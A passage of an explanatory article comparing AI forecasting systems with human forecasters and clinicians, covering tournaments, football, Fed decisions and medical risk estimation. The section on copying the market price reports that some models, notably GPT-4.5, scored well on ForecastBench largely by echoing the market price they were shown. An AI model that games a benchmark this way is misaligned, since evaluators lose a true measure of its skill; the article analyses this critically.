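Wilson (2026) reports a summer score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. This means that if the teams were equal, a gap of at least 0.26 in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% probability that the teams are equal. The gap and p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the last interval in the table. The summer gap is smaller than the spring one but measured less precisely, so the summer season alone is weaker evidence that the teams are close.

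To show that two teams are equal for practical purposes, researchers have to decide in advance what size of gap is too small to matter, and the whole confidence interval for the difference has to fall within that limit. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because an experiment with very few questions would almost never find one, even if one side was much better. If Metaculus had set the limit at 5 points, the spring result would have passed and the summer result would not.

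Individual people still have an advantage over bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. Metaculus ranked individual forecasters by total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 points a question in the spring, as much as a typical Pro, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth.

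Combining bots' forecasts can make them much more accurate. In the spring the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better. Different bots apparently make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Adding weak bots lowers the score, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1. The near tie is therefore between a group of Pros and a selected group of bots, and a single bot is somewhat less accurate than that result suggests.

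### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the AI company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 contest. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots and expected AI to match the best people in about six months.

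According to de Neufville, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on 20 August, before the contest had finished, with 661 points. It was ahead of a person with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen.

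De Neufville calls these results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions. People choose whether to enter, so the best forecasters may have been absent or busy. Each Cup also ranks entrants on a single set of questions, so luck plays some part in who wins. Still, the results show that AI systems can now win a contest against a large field of keen human forecasters.

Not every bot did well in the spring Cup. Metaculus entered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search and a standard prompt, and it finished 33rd against the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. It was also 33rd against all 1,130 people, but most of them forecast on only a few questions. The Preseen system, which came third in the same contest, had many additional components built around its models.

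### What prompting adds

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that most prompts made almost no difference to the accuracy of models' forecasts. They tried 38 prompts on four models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second study added longer prompts that combined several techniques, and two early reasoning models from OpenAI. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but telling models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse.

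That last result seems odd, given that writing out the calculation nearly eliminated errors on the textbook problems. But in a forecast about a ceasefire, the model has to guess the base rate, the hit rate and the false-positive rate, and the formula compounds the errors in those guesses. Bad numbers may therefore do more harm to a Bayesian calculation than to a rough overall judgement.

Metaculus uses one simple prompt for all of its own bots. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability.

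One of Metaculus' own bots, running OpenAI's o1 model with this prompt, won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In the spring of 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus' bots reached the top ten. Only one, which used GPT-5.1 and a news search, reached the top 20.

The winners build much more around their models. According to its developer, GreeneiBot2, the winner of the spring tournament, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages used to resolve each question, and combines many forecasts. Metaculus repeats this description but does not endorse it as the reason for the bot's success. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news on each, discards what is old or irrelevant, and has another model review the reasoning of several others before making a forecast. The developers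 may also have used newer models than Metaculus did, which would explain some of the difference.

Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that such additions are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, though several people in the field thought this too low. Alexander's November article estimates that general models such as Claude or ChatGPT are about six months behind the specialised systems. On either estimate, ordinary models will match today's specialised systems in less than a year, but by then the specialised systems will also have improved, because they run on the new models.

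### Training on past questions

Halawi and colleagues had models write many forecasts, with reasoning, for questions whose answers were already known. They then fine-tuned GPT-4 on the forecasts that were more accurate than the human crowd's and within 15 percentage points of them. They set this limit because forecasts that beat the crowd are often bolder and happen to be right, so training on all of them would have taught the model to be overconfident.

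The extra training improved the system's Brier score only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.179. Without the training or the news search, the score was 0.206, so the news search contributed about three times as much as the training.

Later researchers have used reinforcement learning to reward models directly for accurate forecasts. As in Levy's example of the die, a bad forecast can earn a perfect score by luck. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether the reasoning was good, and the model needs thousands of questions before luck averages out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, until it matched the accuracy of much larger models of the time and was better calibrated.

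Some of the leading systems now include models trained for forecasting. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast were at the top of ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines its own trained models with commercial ones. It keeps the design private, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from training and how much from search and averaging.

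## Which questions favour models and which favour people

The best AI systems and the best human forecasters now have nearly equal overall scores, but those scores average over very different questions. Some need little more than past figures and arithmetic, while others depend on what a few politicians or judges decide. If numeracy accounts for much of the models' progress, they should have caught up with people sooner on the first kind.

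### Questions built from data series

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions only a month or two before they did so on its market questions, which come from prediction platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Cassi AI's system first ranked above the superforecasters on market questions at the end of June. By mid-July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary board, which counts only dataset questions. Shortly before, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had been ahead.

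Bastani and colleagues give the example of a dataset question from September 2025 about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. A forecaster can start with how often that record changes hands. If that happens about once every two years, the chance in any one month is about 1 in 24, so a first estimate is a 96% chance that she keeps it. The forecaster can then check whether a strong rival is due to race that month.

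The question about riots in the Philippines compares a single 30-day period with the average for the year before the question was asked, and a few violent months can pull that average well above the typical month. If ten months had 4 riots each and two had 16, the average would be 6, but only two of the twelve months would exceed it. A sensible starting estimate would then be about 17%, whereas someone who assumed that a month is equally likely to be above or below average would say 50%.

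Models can do this kind of work almost without error when they have the figures and write out their working. They also don't get tired, which helps because a full entry in one round can contain 2,000 of these probabilities, and few people would calculate a base rate for every one. But a statistician could automate much of this work without a language model, so a high score on dataset questions is better evidence of numeracy and patience than of judgement about world events.

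### Market questions that are also about data

The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern new, one-off events. Good Judgment replied that some of them are "dataset questions in market clothing". It pointed to two of the institute's own examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The first can be resolved from sports databases and the second from climate records.

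That is a fair criticism of the two examples, though they don't show how common such questions are. Good Judgment's test is also too broad, because official records settle close elections too, and nobody can forecast those just by extending past results. A question favours models when past figures are a good guide to the answer, whatever source settles it. The temperature question easily meets this condition, and the one about Messi and Ronaldo meets it only partly.

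There are other reasons to doubt that the market scores mostly reflect judgement about new events. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly certain of the outcome. By August 2026, 33 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024 were still open, so the scores lean towards questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment makes the same point about the benchmark in general.

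Cassi's lead on the market questions is also small. Its Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market price's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better. The 95% interval around each figure is about 0.035 wide, seven times the difference between them.

### Yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions

FutureEval lets researchers compare people and bots by question format. In spring 2026 the team of ten bots beat the team of ten Pros on numeric questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver, and lost on the other two formats. The table shows the head-to-head scores that Metaculus published, where a positive score means the bots did better. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes scores vary from question to question as much within each format as they did across the whole tournament, where the standard deviation was about 18 points.

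| Format | Questions | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Rough 95% interval, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 | −7 to 2 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 | −19 to 9 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 3.47 | −5 to 12 |

All three intervals include zero, so the bots could be level with the Pros on every format, but there could also be a real difference of several points. With only nine multiple-choice questions, the comparison on that format shows almost nothing. The interval for numeric questions is probably too narrow, because their scores did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the calculation assumes. Metaculus gave no interval for numeric questions and advised readers not to put much weight on any of the comparisons by format.

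The bots' scores rose by 27 points on numeric questions, 28 on multiple-choice questions and 12 on yes-or-no questions, so their improvement wasn't specific to numeric questions either. Wilson reports that the bot team's overall score in the summer was −0.26, which could mean either that the teams were level on every format or that a lead on some formats cancelled a deficit on others.

A question's format is also a poor guide to whether numeracy helps. For example, one multiple-choice question in the spring was about where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, which a forecaster can estimate from a temperature series. A better comparison would sort questions by whether useful past data exist.

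### Copying the market price

A model can score well on ForecastBench's market questions without forecasting anything, because entrants on the Tournament board see the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. This is why GPT-4.5 still led the models on market questions in October 2025, even though several newer ones had joined the benchmark.

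Copying also made progress look slower than it was. On market questions, the best models that saw prices were improving by 0.015 Brier points a year, compared with 0.036 among models that did not see them.

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Dominus used these pairs to measure how much the price helps. Without it, the models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts slightly worse.

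Few entrants did better than the market. Dominus compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price they were shown. The market reliably beat 442 of them. None was reliably better than the market after correcting for the number of tests.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both pass if each is tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high score on much the same data.

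Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the leading systems forecast independently. Dominus's analysis partly answers this for Cassi, because a system that copied even the freshest price could match the market but not beat it. The question is still open for other systems. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts, but so would be a system that reasoned well and agreed with the market.

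The superforecasters saw the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using a price is sensible because it summarises what many people with money at stake believe, so the useful test is whether a forecaster adds anything to it. Alur and colleagues tested this on questions from busy prediction markets. Their system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. Copying the price could not have produced that improvement, so the system's forecasts contained information that the traders had missed or underweighted.

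### Interest rate decisions

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how accurately an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The detailed account of the test comes from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper ran the AI system on decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep it from using later information, and that the system was about as accurate as the market.

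The system's written reasoning gives a likely explanation. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two of them, the CME's FedWatch tool and the prediction market Polymarket, as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet judge where the market was wrong.

The superforecasters did better on the September 2025 meeting, when the Fed cut rates. They put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system dipped below 90% before it converged on the market. Good Judgment also describes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets moved towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates. A system that follows the market would have moved with them, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

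The company chose these examples, and the test covers little more than a dozen decisions because the Fed meets only about eight times a year. Most of these decisions are easy to predict. Fortune (2026) describes a study of the prediction market Kalshi in which other forecasters were wrong about only one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed cut by half a percentage point. A comparison of forecasters on Fed decisions can therefore depend on one or two surprises.

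On easy Fed meetings, forecasters can gain very little by being certain. If the market gives a cut a 92% chance and the cut happens, the market's Brier score is 0.0064, against 0 for someone who said 100%. If the Fed doesn't cut, the person who said 100% gets the worst possible score.

The superforecasters have a longer record against the market than the AI system does. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that they were 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025, and quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who wrote that their lead "is looking less fluky" as the data accumulate. In Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, Suss reports that they also beat the market in 2023. Since the market's errors are usually small, a 30% advantage may be a small difference in probability. Still, a lead over several years is better evidence than a single meeting would be that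 people can sometimes improve on the market price, which the AI system only matched.

### Models without search against a base rate

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested what six models could forecast from memory, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The models saw only the question, without the market price or any news. Half of the questions resolved after June 2025. Four of the models were Claude models from 2025, and two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 2024.

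The baseline was a constant forecast that gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved yes in that period. On the later questions it had a Brier score of 0.216, where lower is better. The Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, a small but reliable improvement. The larger Qwen scored 0.210, which was indistinguishable from the baseline, and the smaller Qwen did worse, at 0.234.

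The constant is slightly harder to beat than any real forecaster using a base rate, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes and nobody could have known that share exactly in advance. But one constant for every topic is a crude base rate, which makes the results by topic hard to interpret. The table covers the later questions and leaves out two topics with only 14 questions each and a mixed category with 745.

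| Topic | Questions | Brier scores of the four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 to 0.166 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 to 0.190 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 to 0.176 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165 to 0.219 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 to 0.229 |
| Sport | 243 | 0.195 to 0.208 |

The models seem best at weather and worst at sport, but this may be because some topics have more lopsided outcomes. If 85% of the weather questions resolved no, someone who always said 15% would score about 0.13, which is about what three of the four Claude models got. A fair test of skill by topic would compare the models with each topic's own base rate. The geopolitics row mostly reflects a small sample of 34 questions, on which Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

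For Claude Opus on the later questions, the Brier score splits into a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. A forecaster who knew every answer would have a resolution of 0.215, about six times the model's. The model's probabilities roughly matched how often the events happened, but it mostly couldn't tell which questions would resolve yes. Numeracy helps with calibration, but better resolution would have required information about each event, which a model without search doesn't have.

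### Football and the bookmakers

In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to predict each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. All six could search the web and received the same file on both teams. On average, they picked the right result (home win, draw or away win after 90 minutes) in 63.9% of matches. Picking the bookmakers' favourite every time, a strong benchmark, would have been right in 64.4%.

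The models backed the favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. Only Claude Opus 4.8 did better than always picking the favourite, by two matches. The models were right 86.5% of the time in the round of 32, where many matches were lopsided, and 8.3% of the time in the semi-finals. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how uneven a match is and that extra information about the teams doesn't help. But there were only two semi-finals, and the bookmakers' favourite won neither of them within 90 minutes.

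Wang and colleagues also criticise the models for predicting between 8 and 14 draws when 27 matches were drawn. But the models had to name one result, and a draw is rarely the most likely one, even when it has a 26% chance. A forecaster with perfectly accurate probabilities might never pick a draw. Judging whether models underestimate draws requires the probabilities they assign to each result.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected probabilities for the same 104 matches from seven models. The score for each match is the sum of the squared errors for the three possible results, so giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.497 two hours before kick-off, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. None of the differences between models was statistically significant, and the models' probabilities had no consistent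 bias.

Search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512, a bigger change than most of the differences between models. It also brought the models closer to the bookmakers' information. The share of their explanations that mentioned odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher with search. Forecasting two hours before a match instead of 24 improved the score by only 0.002, so late team news seems to have added little.

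A tie with the bookmakers is less impressive than a tie with the Pros would be, because sport leaves less room for skill, and in football even a very good forecaster scores close to an ordinary one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by 0.04 Brier points on sports questions, while the Metaculus Pros beat the same forecaster by 0.13 on Metaculus questions.

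### Why agreement limits what combining can add

The football models agreed with one another and with the bookmakers. In Schröder and colleagues' study, the probabilities from any two models correlated at 0.943 on average. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models agreed on the result in 76% of matches, and a majority vote raised accuracy from an average of 63.9% to 65.4%, a gain of less than two matches.

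For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging follows an exact rule:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

Suppose two models give an event 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average forecast is 70%, with a squared error of 0.09. Averaging the forecasts reduces the error by 0.01, which is the squared distance of each forecast from 70%, and the reduction would be the same if the event had not happened. If the models had given 69% and 71%, the reduction would have been 0.0001, because averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share.

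Schröder and colleagues found that averaging their seven models' forecasts improved the score by 0.0047 over the average model. By the rule above, the models' probabilities were typically only about 4 percentage points from the group's average. The gain may have been small partly because chance causes much of the error in football forecasts, leaving little room for improvement.

On the Polymarket questions, the squared errors of two models correlated at 0.62 on average for events after June 2025, and at 0.75 between Claude models. For events before 2025, many of which could have appeared in the Claude models' training data, the average was 0.42. Li and colleagues suggest that when models have no information about an event, they all hedge in the same way. Some of the correlation arises because two forecasters who lean towards no will both be badly wrong when the answer is yes, however they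 reached their forecasts.

Similar answers from three chatbots are therefore much weaker confirmation of a risk estimate than similar answers from three independent experts, especially if the chatbots come from one company or found the same odds online. Developers of forecasting bots have started to choose models with this in mind. The best open-source bot in Metaculus' spring tournament, nostreambot, includes xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts correlate less with those of the other models. Metaculus suggests testing combinations of strong bots that complement each other.

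The same rule explains how Alur and colleagues could improve on the market's forecasts by mixing in those of a less accurate system. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.10 and the system's is 0.12. An equal mix beats the market only if the two forecasts typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the market gets nearly all the weight, a typical difference of a little over 14 points is enough, but the gain is small.

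## Estimating and describing medical risk

Doctors estimate probabilities every working day. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough and a fever has some idea of how likely pneumonia is, and should revise that estimate when a test result comes back. Medical researchers have counted how often similar patients turn out to have the disease, so some estimates can be checked against known rates.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

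Later studies build on *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4 with clinicians on five short cases from a national survey. In the survey, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had set the reference ranges from published research. In October 2023 the researchers ran GPT-4 on each case 100 times.

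In the table, the average error is the average distance from the reference probability, in percentage points.

| Case | Reference | GPT-4, median | Clinicians, median | GPT-4, average error | Clinicians, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| after positive | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| after negative | 10–19% | 25% | 50% | 10.7 | 39.5 |
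| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| after positive | 3–9% | 8% | 50% | 4.4 | 47.5 |
| after negative | under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), before test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| after positive | 2–11% | 69% | 70% | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| after negative | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 26.2 | 32.2 |
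| after positive | 0–8% | 90% | 80% | 87.8 | 62.2 |
| after negative | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Abstract problem, after positive | 2% | 2% | 95% | 0.04 | 74.4 |
| after negative | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 | 22.9 |

Both GPT-4 and the clinicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia at every stage. Before the test, their estimates were roughly twice the reference figure. After a negative test, the typical clinician still put the chance at about 50%, when the true chance was between 10% and 19%. Experience made little difference, with fully trained doctors estimating 85% before the test and doctors still in training estimating 80%.

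GPT-4's estimate of 25% after a negative test was nearly right because two errors partly cancelled. It started too high, at 72%, and then lowered its estimate too much. The reference ranges imply that a positive test multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6 and a negative test divides them by about 3. GPT-4's medians imply factors of 7.4 and 7.7. The clinicians also overreacted, but less, with factors of about 4.8 and 4. If GPT-4 had reacted correctly to the negative result, it would have gone from 72% to 46%. These figures are rough because they compare the medians of separate sets of answers.

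The overreaction was far worse for cardiac ischaemia. GPT-4's estimate rose from 3%, which was inside the reference range, to 69% after a positive result. That multiplies the odds by about 72, whereas the reference ranges imply a factor of two or three. The clinicians' estimate rose from 10% to 70%, multiplying the odds by 21.

### Why the spread of answers matters

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than clinicians before testing and after a negative result in every case, partly because its answers varied less. The urinary infection case shows this effect. The question described the patient as having an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without any illness, so the right answer was close to zero, which some clinicians noticed but GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's median estimate before the test was further from the right answer than the clinicians' median (26% against 20%), yet its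 average error was smaller (26 points against 32).

Suppose five clinicians estimate a risk at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and the true figure is zero. Their median is 20%, but their average error is 33 points because the average counts the two high answers in full. Five runs of a model that give 20%, 24%, 26%, 30% and 31% have a worse median, 26%, but a smaller average error, about 26 points.

The best measure of error depends on who is using the estimates. A patient normally sees one doctor, so wide disagreement between doctors matters to patients, and the average error captures it. A hospital that pooled several clinicians' estimates would care more about the median, and on this case the pooled clinicians would be more accurate than GPT-4. Pooling many GPT-4 runs would hardly help, because the runs cluster around the same wrong figure.

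The narrow spread explains only part of GPT-4's advantage over the clinicians. After a positive breast cancer test, GPT-4's median estimate was 8%, inside the reference range, while the clinicians' was 50%. On the abstract problem, which can be solved with Bayes' rule, GPT-4 gave the correct 2% almost every time, while the typical clinician answered 95%.

### Later models and real patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It did about as well as GPT-4 before and after testing, and modestly better overall. It improved greatly only on estimates of cardiac ischaemia after a test result, where GPT-4 had done badly. Clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's.

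This study's 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The word "superhuman" was removed before publication in *Science*, and the results on probabilities did little to support it. The evidence for it came from other tasks, especially a comparison on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors and the o1 model each listed possible diagnoses from the patients' records, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. With only the notes from the patient's arrival, o1 listed the right diagnosis or something very close for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted, the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 82% and the doctors at 79% and 70%.

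Decisions about further tests and treatment depend on whether the top diagnosis has a 30% or a 90% chance of being right, and a list of diagnoses doesn't include that probability. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss.

Language models still tend to let one result outweigh everything else. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026) compares models with four emergency physicians in China on real cases of chest pain. Four models outscored the physicians on one measure, and the physicians had the highest costs, which the researchers attribute to a habit of ordering extra tests to protect themselves. But when models got a case wrong despite having all the evidence, they tended to base the diagnosis on a single test value. Over-diagnosis and fixation on heart failure, an abnormal laboratory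 value or another organ accounted for about 40% of these errors. The researchers note that emergency physicians start from the patient's history and adjust as the trend in the results becomes clear.

### Ten-year heart risk

Doctors estimate some medical risks with a formula rather than by judgement. European cardiologists use SCORE2, which takes a person's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol and calculates the chance of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. Guidelines then class the person's risk as low-to-moderate, high or very high, with cut-offs that depend on age. They classify people who already have heart disease, and some with diabetes or kidney disease, without using the formula.

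*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and eight clinicians on this task. A cardiologist wrote notes on 30 invented patients, and three others agreed on the correct risk class for each. The models read the notes in Portuguese and in English, picked out the risk factors, calculated the risk if the formula applied, and chose a class. The clinicians classified the patients from the Portuguese notes.

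The researchers measured agreement with the committee on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. An error of two classes counts four times as much as an error of one. GPT-4o scored highest of the models at 0.69, just ahead of GPT-5 at 0.68. The small GPT-5 Nano scored lowest, at 0.40. The clinicians' pooled classifications scored 0.52. The article says that five models equalled or beat this benchmark, but its published scores show eight models at 0.52 or above.

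With only 30 patients, these results don't reliably separate the best models from the clinicians. GPT-4o's 95% interval (0.44 to 0.84) overlaps the clinicians' (0.28 to 0.67). Individual clinicians' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and the highest was well above every model's.

The clinicians' mistakes were smaller, though. In 240 classifications, no clinician was wrong by two classes, which means calling a very-high-risk patient low-to-moderate or the reverse. Six of the 11 models made such errors, 21 times in about 650 classifications. GPT-5 Nano made a third of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 made two even though its agreement score of 0.57 was above the clinicians' average. The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, made none. A two-class error can send home a patient who needs treatment now, while a one-class error may delay treatment a little.

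Ten of the 11 models underestimated patients' risk class more often than they overestimated it. Underestimation is the more worrying error because guidelines reserve stronger treatment for the higher classes. The choice of patients partly explains this pattern, since 12 of the 30 belonged in the top class, which can only be underestimated, and only five belonged in the bottom one. But the models' risk percentages were also too low on average, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

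### Leaving the sums to a calculator

The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, so the errors came after that step. When Ferreira Santos and colleagues put each model's extracted figures into a spreadsheet with the real formula, agreement with the committee on the 20 patients to whom the formula applied rose from between 0.15 and 0.61 to between 0.85 and 0.90. The class a model gave often didn't match its own percentage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched in only 15 of 40 answers.

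The prompt didn't include the formula or the cut-offs, so the models had to recall them from training. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), an audit of a widely used test of medical arithmetic that covers 55 calculators, points out that doctors look the formula up or use a program. It also found more than 20 errors in the test's calculators, including wrong coefficients and missing criteria, so some answers that the test marked wrong may have been right. The audit proposes putting the formula in the prompt and testing whether the model can pick out the right inputs.

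This division of labour also does well on real records. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026), Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues had a language model extract data from the documents of patients at a heart centre, and ordinary software compute the scores. These scores were more accurate than those the patients' own doctors had recorded. A doctor with a calculator and time to use it would be harder to beat, but patients get the scores that busy doctors record.

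A model that can recall a formula may still not apply it. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a simple points system for the risk of a blood clot in the lungs. A patient gets 1 point for being over 65, 3 for an earlier clot, 2 for coughing up blood and 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more. A patient with all four scores 11, the minimum for "high" risk. Given a list of the findings without the name of the score, Claude assigned each one the published number of points, 20 times out of 20.

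Heston and Hwang described all 384 possible patients and asked for a one-word rating of low, intermediate or high risk. Claude's answers matched the score for 63% of patients when the prompt listed only the findings that were present, and for 42% when it also listed each absent one. With the absent findings listed, as they often are in doctors' notes, Claude called 24% of the high-risk patients low-risk, compared with 1.4% without them.

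These patients are invented and the score is only a rule of thumb, so disagreeing with it isn't always wrong. But Claude's answers were also inconsistent with each other. In 2% to 3% of comparisons, Claude gave a lower risk class to the patient who had all of the other's risk factors and at least one more. Repeating the same question changed the class for about a quarter of patients.

Writing out the arithmetic eliminated most errors on Jhang's Bayesian problems, but here the instruction to answer in one word discouraged it. Claude showed its working anyway in 14% to 38% of replies. When those replies named the Geneva score and stated a total, the total was right only 53% of the time with absent findings listed, compared with 92% without them. Some of the wrong totals matched a simplified version of the score.

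A medical calculator helps only if the model chooses the right one. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,009 multiple-choice questions about which of 35 calculators suits a given case. On a subset of 100 questions, the best of nine models, OpenAI's o1, answered 66% correctly, while two medical trainees averaged 79.5%. The intervals around these figures overlap slightly, and newer models may do better. About half of the leading models' errors came from misunderstanding the case, and only 7% from not knowing the calculators. In the heart study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly ruled out SCORE2 for 55% of the patients it should have been used for.

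### Next-word probabilities as disease probabilities

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested two openly available models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, on data from 660 hospital patients. The models received each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results as text and had to judge whether the patient had sepsis (43% did), an irregular heartbeat (16%) or heart failure (11%). The study evaluated both the models' stated probabilities and their internal probabilities of answering "yes".

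The researchers took pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without, and measured how often the ill patient got the higher probability. Guessing would achieve 50%. The internal probabilities averaged 49.9% and the stated ones 50.9%, so neither was useful for telling which patient was ill. A conventional statistical program trained on the same kind of data from the same hospital did better on all three diseases.

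The internal probabilities always lay between 32.3% and 33.7%, regardless of the patient or disease. Such forecasts have almost no resolution, and they aren't calibrated either, since they are about three times the true rate of heart failure. The stated probabilities were erratic. Llama's figures for heart failure were off by 77 points on average, but by only 1 point when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. A model can get an average error that small by giving everyone roughly the base rate, as Anna did with her rain forecasts.

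These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered without reasoning from a bare list of measurements. Gao and colleagues didn't ask clinicians to try the same task, which many would find hard without seeing the patient. The study is no evidence that a stronger model would do as badly when it states a probability. It does give clear reason for caution about internal probabilities, because it adds evidence from real patients to the GPT-4o marble results.

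### What "rare" and "common" mean

Doctors and medicine leaflets often describe a side effect as "rare" or "common" instead of giving a percentage. This avoids figures that much of the public finds hard to understand, but leaves patients to guess how big the risk is. The European Commission's guidance for leaflets defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and a "rare" one as affecting between 0.01% and 0.1%.

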